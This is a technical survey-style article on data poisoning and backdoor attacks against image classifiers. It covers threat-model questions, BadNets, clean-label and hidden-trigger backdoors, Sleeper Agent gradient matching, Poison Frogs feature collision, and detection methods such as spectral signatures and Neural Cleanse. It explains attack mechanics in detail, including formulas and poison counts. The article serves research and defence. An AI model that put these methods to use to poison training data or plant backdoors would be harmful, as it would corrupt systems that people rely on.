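# Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers as the Baseline for Threat Models in Other Domains

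## What a poisoning attack is and how its threat model is stated

A poisoning attack changes a machine-learning model's behaviour by altering its training data. The attacker acts before or during training, and the damage appears when the finished model is in use. In evasion, the other well-known attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and manipulates its inputs. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that the taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute, lists poisoning as a class of training-time attack. Researchers developed most of the methods and vocabulary on image classifiers and have since applied them to malware detectors, tabular data, speech, graphs and language models.

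### How a few added examples move a decision boundary

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, such as photographs of road signs, each paired with the sign's name. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers on the examples match the labels as closely as possible. This produces a decision boundary, a line or surface that separates the classes in the space of possible inputs. The training procedure does not check where the examples came from.

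Suppose each input is a single number and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages of two classes. Class A has the examples 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, and class B has 7, 8 and 9, which average 8, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker now adds two examples with the value 12 and the label A. The average of A rises to 6 and the boundary moves to 7, so a B input at 6 is now misclassified as A, although the attacker changed neither that input nor any of the six original examples.

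Much of this shift depended on the false labels. If a person checks the labels, the attacker can only add examples that really belong to A, and two of those at 4.5, for example, would move the boundary only to 5.5. The shift also depends on the size of the dataset. With 300 examples in each class and the same averages, the two points at 12 would move the boundary from 5 to about 5.03. But a single point at 1,206 labeled A would move it to 7 again, so we can't say how many examples an attacker needs without specifying how strange an example may look.

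Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did the same to a real learning algorithm. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. They trained one on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Then they took an image of one digit, gave it the label of the other, and changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the error on a separate set of images. The error was 2–5% when this one image was only mislabelled, and 15–20% after its pixels had been changed. The lower stroke of the 7 labelled "1" had straightened, so that it looked somewhat like a 1. These were example runs on very small training sets, and the results varied considerably between runs, so the figures demonstrate the mechanism but are a poor guide to the effect on a deployed system.

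### Three goals

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, groups the attacks by what the attacker wants. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

- An **availability attack** lowers the model's accuracy in general. The poisoned examples rotate the boundary, and many ordinary stop signs come out as speed limits. The literature also calls these attacks indiscriminate.
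- A **targeted attack** causes an error on specific, unmodified test inputs. One particular stop sign comes out as a speed limit, and the classifier still gets most other signs right.
- A **backdoor attack** makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a trigger, a pattern of the attacker's choosing. Any stop sign with the pattern on it comes out as a speed limit, and clean signs come out correctly.

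Papers differ on whether backdoors count as targeted attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* includes them, whereas *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, uses "targeted" only for errors on specific test inputs. The narrower sense is more useful because a backdoor attacker must apply the trigger at test time, while a targeted attacker need not do anything at that stage.

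### Three ways in

In training from scratch, the victim trains a model from random parameters but collects data from sources that an attacker can reach. Biggio and colleagues gave the example of malware repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks), where an outsider usually cannot edit the existing database but can send it new files. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that classifiers that retrain on data gathered in operation are open to the same approach. According to *SAGE*, Carlini and colleagues showed that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the dataset indexes.

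In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a pretrained model and adapts it with newly collected data. In the setting that Cinà and colleagues describe, the victim keeps the feature extractor (the part of the network that turns an input into an internal representation) fixed and trains only the final layer, which classifies the input from that representation. An attacker who knows the feature extractor can then work out in advance what representation a poisoned image will have. The attacker largely loses this advantage when the victim retrains the whole network.

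The third route for an attacker is outsourced training, in which the victim supplies a dataset and a third party returns a finished model. A malicious trainer controls the data, the labels and the procedure, and the victim never sees what went into the model. The victim can still test the model on held-out images. That test would immediately expose an ordinary availability attack, but it would miss a backdoor because the model still classifies clean inputs correctly. An availability attack can escape detection by this test only if it harms something other than accuracy. For example, "sponge" poisoning, which Cinà and several co-authors proposed, slows the model's predictions.

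### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Success rates mean little without one. In his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, Cinà complains that researchers have compared attacks built on quite different assumptions. An attacker who knows or controls less faces a harder task, so a lower success rate in that case is not evidence of a worse method.

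The survey's framework adapts an earlier one by Muñoz-González and colleagues. It classifies an attacker's *goal* by the kind of violation, by whether the attack targets particular inputs or any input, and by whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. An integrity violation lets errors through while the system otherwise works normally, an availability violation disrupts normal service, and a privacy violation leaks information.

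*Knowledge* covers the training data, the model (with its parameters and training algorithm) and the test inputs. Cinà and colleagues added the test inputs, which earlier work had not listed explicitly, because they found that some attacks depend on knowing them. Several targeted attacks on images optimise the poison against the same picture that the researchers later use to measure success. If the victim's input comes from a camera, the light and angle will differ, so the attacker cannot know the exact pixels beforehand and the attack may not work.

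A white-box attacker has full knowledge. An attacker with less knowledge can train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's, craft the poison against the surrogate, and hope that it transfers. The survey classifies this as black-box, although it acknowledges that such an attacker has partial knowledge of the data or the model. Grey-box is the more precise term, and black-box is better reserved for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model and training procedure.

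*Capability* covers how the attacker gains access to the training data, what share of it they control, what changes they may make to each example and its label, and whether they can also alter inputs at test time.

### The attack as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses data, the victim trains on them, and the attacker's score depends on the model that results. Cinà and colleagues write this for an availability attack as

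$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta).$$

The right-hand part describes the victim's training. $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the attacker's examples after a change $\delta$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model. Training picks the parameters $\theta^{\star}$ that minimize the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, on the two sets together. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks the $\delta$ from the permitted changes $\Delta$ that maximizes the trained model's loss $L$ on clean validation data $\mathcal{V}$. In the numerical example, the victim's part amounts to taking two averages, and $\delta$ determines where the added points lie.

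For a targeted attack the upper level becomes

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star}) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the target inputs with the answers that the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate elsewhere, which keeps the victim unsuspecting. A backdoor attack has the same form, except that the inputs in $\mathcal{V}_t$ carry the trigger.

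The problem is difficult because $\theta^{\star}$ depends on $\delta$. Every time the attacker moves a poisoned example, the victim's best parameters change too. For an SVM, Biggio and colleagues could calculate this change directly, because the solution shifts smoothly as long as the same training points still determine the boundary. Their method takes a small step, retrains, and repeats. For a neural network, the equivalent calculation requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters, which takes time proportional to the cube of that number. Much of the work on images consists of ways to avoid this calculation, and each shortcut adds its own assumptions.

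Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, define the trained model as the output of a specified training run, with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, rather than as "the parameters with the smallest loss". This is closer to practice, since neural-network training seldom reaches an exact minimum. They can then find the worst possible attack and prove that no worse one exists, but so far only for small linear models, and the proof holds for one random seed.

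### From worms and spam to images

The first attacks came from computer security. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked programs that derive an internet worm's fingerprint from suspicious network traffic. The attacker sends non-worm traffic crafted to be grouped with the worm's, so the program can no longer extract an accurate fingerprint. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, noted that worm detection resembles spam filtering because in both, a classifier must decide which samples in a stream are malicious. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages. They also showed "focused" attacks that stopped a victim from receiving specific emails. These count as targeted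 attacks by today's definitions, and they came nine years before the date Cinà and colleagues give for the first ones.

Researchers were also developing a general vocabulary for attacks. The 2012 SVM paper distinguishes causative attacks, which target the training data, from exploratory ones, which target the finished classifier. This distinction comes from earlier work that includes *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). According to the survey, a paper on label flipping, also from 2012, gave the first two-level formulation, which became a common mathematical form for poisoning attacks. The SVM experiments already used images of digits, partly because readers can see how the attack changes them.

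Images became the default around 2017, when backdoor and targeted attacks on deep networks multiplied. In 2022 the survey sorted around 45 attack methods from computer vision alone. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of much larger models, still uses the same categories, sorting poisoning by the attacker's goal, the treatment of labels, the attacker's knowledge and the type of training.

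### The claim of generality, and six questions to test it

Cinà and colleagues write mostly about vision, but they argue in their abstract that their systematisation also covers attacks and defences for other kinds of data. They give little support for this claim. In a short section, they list work on spam, malware, network traffic, audio, video, language and graphs and, citing lack of space, offer their framework as "a useful starting point" for reading it. They do not apply the framework step by step to an attack from any of these fields.

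The claim is almost necessarily true in one sense, because the formula fits any data when $\Delta$, the set of permitted changes, can hold whatever a field requires. For the same reason, the formula doesn't specify what an attacker of a malware detector or a speech recogniser can do. The assumptions that researchers usually make for images may not hold in other domains, and six questions help identify those assumptions.

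1. **Who can insert data?** The answer may be anyone with a website, a contributor to a shared repository, or only the company that does the training.

2. **How much?** There are two measures. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the training set, and the poison count is the absolute number of examples. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a recent backdoor paper on images, gives the attacker a fraction of the set. Sosnin and colleagues allow up to a fixed number of examples. For one dataset each converts into the other, but they part ways as datasets grow. If an attack needs a constant rate, a larger dataset means more work for the attacker; if it needs a constant count, the work stays the same while the share shrinks towards nothing. Small rates can also mislead: 0.01% of 400 million images is 40,000 images.

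3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** In a clean-label attack every altered example still has the label a human would give it. The opposite extreme is label flipping, where the attacker changes the labels and leaves the examples as they were.

4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** Biggio and colleagues assumed knowledge of the learning algorithm and of the training set. They called the second assumption generally unrealistic and defended it as a worst case, adding that an attacker could substitute similar data. Later work on images often makes the same assumption.

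5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** For images the usual answer is a perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a bound of 8/255 means that none may move by more than 8 steps. A yes-or-no column in a table cannot move by 8/255, and a program has to go on running after the attacker has edited it.

6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** A backdoor does nothing until someone presents the trigger. On a digital image that takes a few altered pixels, whereas on a real road sign the pattern has to survive changes of light and camera angle, which few of the backdoor studies in the 2022 survey had tested.

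## BadNets and later backdoor attacks on image classifiers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the backdoor attack that most later work on images builds on. The paper first considers outsourced training, where the customer specifies the network's architecture (how many layers, of what size) and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on held-out images. The provider must use that architecture but can otherwise do anything, including setting parameters by hand.

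An attacker who could choose the architecture could run a second network alongside the image classifier to detect the trigger and override the classifier's answer. Gu and colleagues asked whether training could make the single network specified by the customer do both jobs.

### Digits, traffic signs and retraining

The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies and gives them the label that the trigger should produce. The attacker then adds the copies to the original training set and trains the network on the combined set.

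Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. In one version, the attack aimed to make the network misclassify one chosen digit as another when the trigger was present. They tested all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The network classified at least 99.9% of triggered test images as the attacker intended, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network had to classify every triggered digit as the next one up. This failed on only 0.56% of triggered images, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data.

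The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of American road signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. With the bomb, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it does.

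In the third experiment, the victim downloaded the backdoored American network and adapted it to Swedish signs. The victim kept the convolutional layers, which extract shapes from the image, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network adapted from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker itself accounts for only a small part of the backdoored network's drop in accuracy.

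The backdoor survived the user's retraining because it was in the last convolutional layer, which the retraining didn't change. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons there that were active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and to 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% fall in the paper's abstract matches this amplified version, not the plain one. The goal was also weaker than with the stop signs, since any wrong answer counted as a success.

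### Why the network learns the trigger and keeps its accuracy

Suppose a training image shows a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labelled "speed limit". Everything in the picture except the square indicates "stop", so the network can only reduce its error on this example by memorising it or by using the square. Because the square is the same in all the poisoned copies, a single detector for it, strongly connected to the speed-limit output, corrects the error on all of them and does not respond to clean signs. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that detected the trigger pattern. They found none in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles and the network has to build its detector over several layers.

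Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, give a formula that makes the same point more generally. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the training data carries the trigger and the label $t$, and that the network learns the true probabilities in the data it receives. The probability it assigns to $t$ for an input $x$ is then

$$P_{\text{poisoned}}(t \mid x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,P(t \mid x) + \rho\,q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,q(x)},$$

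where $p(x)$ is how common $x$ is among clean images, $q(x)$ is how common it is among triggered ones, and $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that a clean network would give. For an ordinary clean image $q(x)$ is practically zero, so the formula returns $P(t \mid x)$ and clean accuracy stays where it was. For a triggered image $p(x)$ is practically zero and the result is close to 1, even if $\rho$ is small.

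For example, suppose $\rho$ is 1% and a triggered image from another class is 1,000 times rarer among clean images than among triggered ones. The formula then gives 91%, compared with only 1% if the image were equally common in both. This is why a bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark makes such a good trigger. But the formula assumes a perfect learner with unlimited data. A real network has to generalise from the poisoned examples it gets, and the attack's success rate depends heavily on how many there are.

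This argument also applies to classifiers that are not neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The attack put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the images and relabelled them. Success rates ranged from 96.7% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

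For the two linear models, the likely reason is that they give each pixel position its own weight, and a large weight on a corner that is nearly always black does little harm on clean images. But the test is easy for the attacker, because the object is always in the middle, the trigger never moves, and even the lowest poisoning rate amounts to 400 images. So the result is good evidence that simple classifiers are vulnerable in principle, but weak evidence about photographs or small poison counts.

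### An attacker who can only add pictures

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker with far less knowledge and access than the malicious provider. This attacker doesn't know the architecture, has never seen the training set and takes no part in training. In their example, an insider slips a few labelled photographs into the training data for a face-recognition system so that it will later mistake him for a colleague with access to the building. The experiments used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people.

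In the simplest attack, the attacker makes five copies of one face photograph, each with a little random noise, and labels them with another person's name. In all ten runs, the network classified every new noisy copy of the photograph as that person. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a targeted attack than to a backdoor, because it uses no pattern that also works on other faces.

A real backdoor needed more images. Using a picture of purple sunglasses pasted onto other people's faces, Chen and colleagues reached a success rate of around 90% with 57 poisoned images, while accuracy on clean faces stayed near 98%. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network's confidence was at least 85%, which is stricter than usual.

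Fifty-seven images in 600,000 is a poisoning rate of less than 0.01%, but this rate understates how heavily the attack poisoned the training data for the target person. The dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average, so 57 images are roughly a tenth of those under the target's name. Each training pass also drew the same number of images for every name.

The attack's success also depended on the pattern. When the attacker made the glasses faint in the training images and fully visible only at test time, 57 images were still enough for the purple sunglasses. With large black-framed glasses, the same number of images gave a success rate of 7.25%. The frames cover less of the face, which may be why they were harder for the network to learn. With 577 images, every pattern worked more than 90% of the time.

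Real glasses also gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing them from five angles, then tested each person's photos on a network poisoned only with images of other people. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough to reach a 100% success rate for two of the five friends, but the rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

Both of these papers call their attack a backdoor, but the attacker trains the model in one and contributes data in the other. Later papers often treat these two threat models as one. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, for instance, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) describe the threat model of Gu and colleagues as one in which the attacker supplies poisoned data and the victim trains the model.

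An attacker can carry out the patch attack by poisoning the training data alone, without controlling the rest of training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the attack this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set, were enough for a very effective backdoor. However, Gu and colleagues needed direct access to the weights to strengthen the backdoor in their Swedish traffic-sign classifier.

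### Types of trigger

The survey by Cinà and colleagues divides triggers into patches, functional triggers and semantic triggers. A *patch* replaces a small group of neighbouring pixels, like the yellow square. It can be a physical sticker, but anyone who looks at the poisoned images can see it.

A *functional* trigger transforms the whole image. Chen and colleagues blended a second picture $k$ into a face $x$ according to $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second picture shows. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a cartoon cat looked like a watermark, but a picture of random noise was hard to notice. With 115 noise-blended training images, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time when the test images had the same faint noise and 97.4% when the attacker raised their $\alpha$ to 0.5. Warping triggers bend the image slightly, and frequency triggers change its fine wave-like components.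 These attacks are hard to carry out on a physical object because the attacker must alter the whole image before the classifier receives it.

A *semantic* trigger is something that could naturally be in the picture, such as sunglasses or a facial expression. The risk for the attacker is that other people could activate the backdoor by accident, but in experiments by Chen and colleagues, other pairs of glasses never activated it.

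With any of these, the attacker may apply the same trigger to every image or compute a different, *sample-specific* trigger for each. The 2026 attack by Wang and colleagues uses sample-specific triggers. A small network, the generator, produces a faint perturbation for each image within a bound ε. The attacker relabels the altered images, as in the older attacks, but trains the generator with a new rule that follows from the formula above. This rule steers triggered images towards regions where clean images are scarce, so that $p(x)$ is small compared with $q(x)$.

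This also helps against a defender who fine-tunes the finished model on clean images to erase the backdoor. The defender has few clean examples near the triggered ones, so fine-tuning corrects little there. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99% before any defence on four image datasets. After fine-tuning defences, the attack's success rates were 50 to 85 percentage points higher than those of the strongest rival attacks. These results come from the inventors' own tests. Unlike a patch attack, this attack requires clean data and a classifier trained on them to prepare the generator. The attacker must then run the generator on every test image, so a sticker can't serve as the trigger.

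### Backdoors with correct labels

All the attacks so far give altered images the wrong label, so a person who looks through the data may notice a dog labeled as a bird. To test how easily such images could be found, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to find the images that fitted their labels worst in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. Around 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits.

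The attacker's obvious remedy, putting the patch only on images that already belong to the target class, largely fails. If a picture of a bird is labeled "bird", the network can classify it from the bird and does not need to learn to rely on the patch. Even when Turner and colleagues put the patch on a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

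Their solution was to make the image harder to classify before adding the patch. In the more effective of two versions, the attacker changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the error of a separately trained network. The image still looks like a bird to a person, but its features are harder for the network to learn from, so the network relies on the patch. The limit on these changes applies to the whole image instead of to each pixel, and is about 5 steps out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

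Turner and colleagues also checked the explanation directly. During training, the network's error on the poisoned images was low with the patch in place but remained high when they removed it, so the network had evidently not learned to recognise the birds in these images.

In the other version, a generative model moved the image part of the way towards another class. This worked less well, possibly because it left the pictures blurry. A network can learn to use the patch when there is no other evidence, and still ignore it on a sharp test image with clear features of another class. The pixel changes in the first version put features of a wrong class into the image, so the network has to learn that the patch outweighs them.

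Another obstacle was that many victims randomly flip and crop their images during training, which made a patch in one corner essentially useless. Turner and colleagues put the patch in all four corners, after which flipping and cropping improved the attack. They also made the patch fainter in the training images. The attack then needed about 300 poisoned images, but using a fully visible patch at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% in cases where the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time.

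With this method, the labels look correct on inspection, but the attacker needs to know more. The main experiments assume full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, and access to data like the victim's. Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only images from a different dataset and mixed them into the poisons pixel by pixel. This attack was generally weaker but still worked better than the patch alone.

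**Hiding the trigger in feature space.** Even a faint patch is still present in the training data. Saha and colleagues removed it. Say that the attacker wants dogs with the patch to come out as cats. The attacker takes a cat photograph $t$ and a dog photograph with the patch, $\tilde{s}$, and looks for an image $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z} \; \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon,$$

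where $f$ is the feature extractor and $\epsilon$ is 16 out of 255. To a person $z$ is a cat, and "cat" is its correct label. Its internal representation, however, is close to that of a dog with the patch. A victim who trains a final layer on such images moves the boundary so that patched dogs fall on the cat side, although no image in the training data ever contained the patch. The idea of making two images collide in feature space comes from an earlier targeted attack, Poison Frogs.

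One such pair would work for only one dog and one position of the patch. Saha and colleagues therefore drew new dogs and new positions at each step of the optimisation, and matched each poisoned image with the patched dog nearest to it in feature space. In their main test, the patch covered less than 2% of the picture and could appear anywhere in it. Adding the patch reduced accuracy on images the attacker had not used from 98% to 40%. The classifier had only two classes, so it assigned about 60% of the patched images to the attacker's class.

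The trigger stays secret until the attacker uses it. But the attack depends on a feature extractor that the attacker knows and the victim leaves largely unchanged. In later retests, the attack was ineffective against victims who train from scratch.

**Training from scratch.** Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, kept the hidden trigger and the correct labels and dropped the fixed feature extractor. Their method addresses the two-level problem directly, by a shortcut called gradient matching. A gradient is the direction in parameter space that increases a loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Let $L_{\text{train}}$ be the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the loss that measures the attacker's aim, that dogs with the patch come out as cats. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

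$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}} \rVert}.$$

This is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If they point the same way, an ordinary training step on the poisoned images also moves the victim's model towards the backdoor.

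The attacker can't see the victim's gradients and has to estimate them with a surrogate model. A surrogate trained only on clean data gives misleading gradients, because the victim will train on poisoned data. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate several times while crafting the images, each time using the current poisons. They also choose to alter the images with the largest gradients, because these have the most influence on training. Together, these additions raised the success rate by more than 250%.

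On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 16/255 per pixel, the success rate depended strongly on the poison count:

| Poisoned images (of 50,000) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7% |
| 100 | 49.8% |
| 250 | 72.5% |
| 500 | 85.3% |

Accuracy on clean images was 92.2% with 500 poisoned images, against 92.3% without any. These tests were grey-box, because the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim but different starting parameters. Souri and colleagues report that the attack also works when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. But their procedure starts by training the surrogate on the victim's training set, so an attacker who knows nothing about the model may still need a good copy of the data. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' work had no knowledge of the model or the training data, and succeeded with wrong labels and a visible pattern.

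### Two detection methods and what they rely on

In 2018, Tran, Li and Mądry published spectral signatures, a method for finding poisoned examples in training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal representation of every image with a given label. After subtracting the average for that label, the defender finds the direction in which the representations vary most. The defender then deletes the images that lie furthest out along that direction and trains again.

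This detection method relies on a pattern in how backdoored networks represent images. Clean images of one class have similar representations, while images with the trigger share a strong extra component that shifts their representations in the same direction. The pattern may be absent if no training image contains the trigger. Saha and colleagues tested the method on their own attack and found that it missed most of the poisoned images.

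A further problem is that the representations come from a network that has already learned from the poison. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured how much this matters for FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. FLIP's attacker first trains networks on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, then searches for labels on the clean images that would make a new network train in the same way. With 3% of the labels changed and a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the network assigned 99.7% of triggered images to the attacker's class. With a corner patch, Dey and Islam obtained only 32.4%, although FLIP's inventors had reported 99.9%.

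They then checked whether each image's label agreed with the labels of its nearest neighbours, using different sets of representations. The score was the probability that a mislabelled image looks more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 0.5. For dogs relabelled as cats, the check scored 0.546 on the poisoned network's own representations and 0.967 on those of a public image network that had never received the labels. The same architecture trained on correct labels gave 0.995, so the weakness came from learning the poison, not from the type of network. Spectral signatures is a different method, but it also usually works with the poisoned network's representations. SPECTRE, a more robust method in the same family as spectral signatures, stopped the attack on another pair of classes but had to delete 20% of every class.

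Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, examines the finished model and needs only some clean images, so a customer can use it on a purchased network without knowing how it was trained. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images to that class, whatever their true class. In a clean network, the patch must be large for every class, because changing a few pixels is not enough to move images from the other classes into it. If the network has a backdoor, one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, and the search recovers something like the attacker's trigger.

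The method thus assumes that the trigger is small and works the same way on every image. A patch fits this description, but a blended picture or a warp covers the whole image, and a sample-specific attack has no common pattern to recover. Attacks such as Sleeper Agent use a small patch at test time but apply it only to images from one source class, so a search for a patch that works on images of all classes may miss it.

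### The six questions for image backdoors

1. **Who can insert data?** For Gu and colleagues it is the company that trains the network, and for Chen and colleagues an insider who helps to collect the data. Saha and colleagues and Souri and colleagues only need the victim to download images that the attacker has put online.

2. **How much?** Usually between about 50 and 600 images, but the totals differ too much for a direct comparison. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to just 800 clean ones of the target class. Gu and colleagues reported success with 10% of the digit data and had little reason to economise, since their attacker owned the whole training set.

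3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** Yes for BadNets, the face-recognition attack and the sample-specific attack. The other three image-altering attacks need only images that a human labeller would put in the target class anyway, and FLIP needs only the labels.

4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** Chen and colleagues assume no knowledge of either. The correct-label attacks assume a good deal more: the architecture and similar data for Turner and colleagues, the exact feature extractor for Saha and colleagues, and the training data for Souri and colleagues. The malicious trainer knows everything except the customer's test images.

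5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** BadNets has no limit, because the customer never sees the poisoned images. The hidden-trigger attacks allow 16 steps out of 255 per pixel. Turner and colleagues limit the total change to the image and checked by eye that the labels still looked right. All these limits concern the training images, and at test time the patch is usually in plain view.

6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** Yes, in every case. For a patch or a pair of glasses this means access to the object or the face in front of the camera, and for blended, warped and sample-specific triggers it generally means access to the image file.

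## Poison Frogs and later clean-label attacks on a single image

A backdoor is no use to an attacker who can't present the trigger. Guards at a security desk, for example, may not let anyone face the camera in purple sunglasses. A targeted attack avoids this problem by causing an error on one specific, unaltered input, called the target. An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target to the training data under the wrong label and let the network memorise it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to cause the same error with correctly labelled images, which an attacker could leave online for a data-collection program to pick up.

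### Feature collision

The attack involves three images. The target $t$ is, say, a photograph of a fish that the attacker wants the classifier to call a dog. The base $b$ is an ordinary photograph of a dog. The poison $p$ starts as a copy of the base, and the attacker changes its pixels until the feature extractor $f$ gives it nearly the same internal representation as the fish. The poison is the solution of

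$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far apart the poison and the target are in feature space, and bringing it close to zero produces the collision. The second measures how far the poison's pixels have moved from those of the dog photograph, so keeping it small keeps the picture looking like a dog. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too large, the poison remains an ordinary dog picture and has no effect, but if it is too small, a person may notice that the picture has been altered. The algorithm alternates between changing the pixels to bring the poison's representation closer to the fish's and moving every pixel part of the way back towards the dog photograph.

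The victim collects the poison, a person correctly labels it "dog", and the victim trains a final layer on the features. Suppose that each image has only two features. The training dogs are at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the training fish are at (4, 0) and (4, 2), so the boundary with the widest margin is the vertical line $x = 2$. The target fish, which is not in the training data, is at (3, 3), on the fish side. Now the attacker adds a poison labeled "dog" at almost the same point as the target. The boundary has to pass between this poison and the fish at (4, 2), and the boundary with the widest margin is now the line $x - y = 1$. Every training image is still on the correct side, but the target is now on the dog side with the poison.

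In the main experiment, the victim used InceptionV3, a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, as a fixed feature extractor and trained a final layer on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison image, and it succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on this task. The results were the same when each pixel of the poison could change by at most 2 steps out of 255.

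The task favored the attacker, however, because the final layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images and could fit all of them perfectly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

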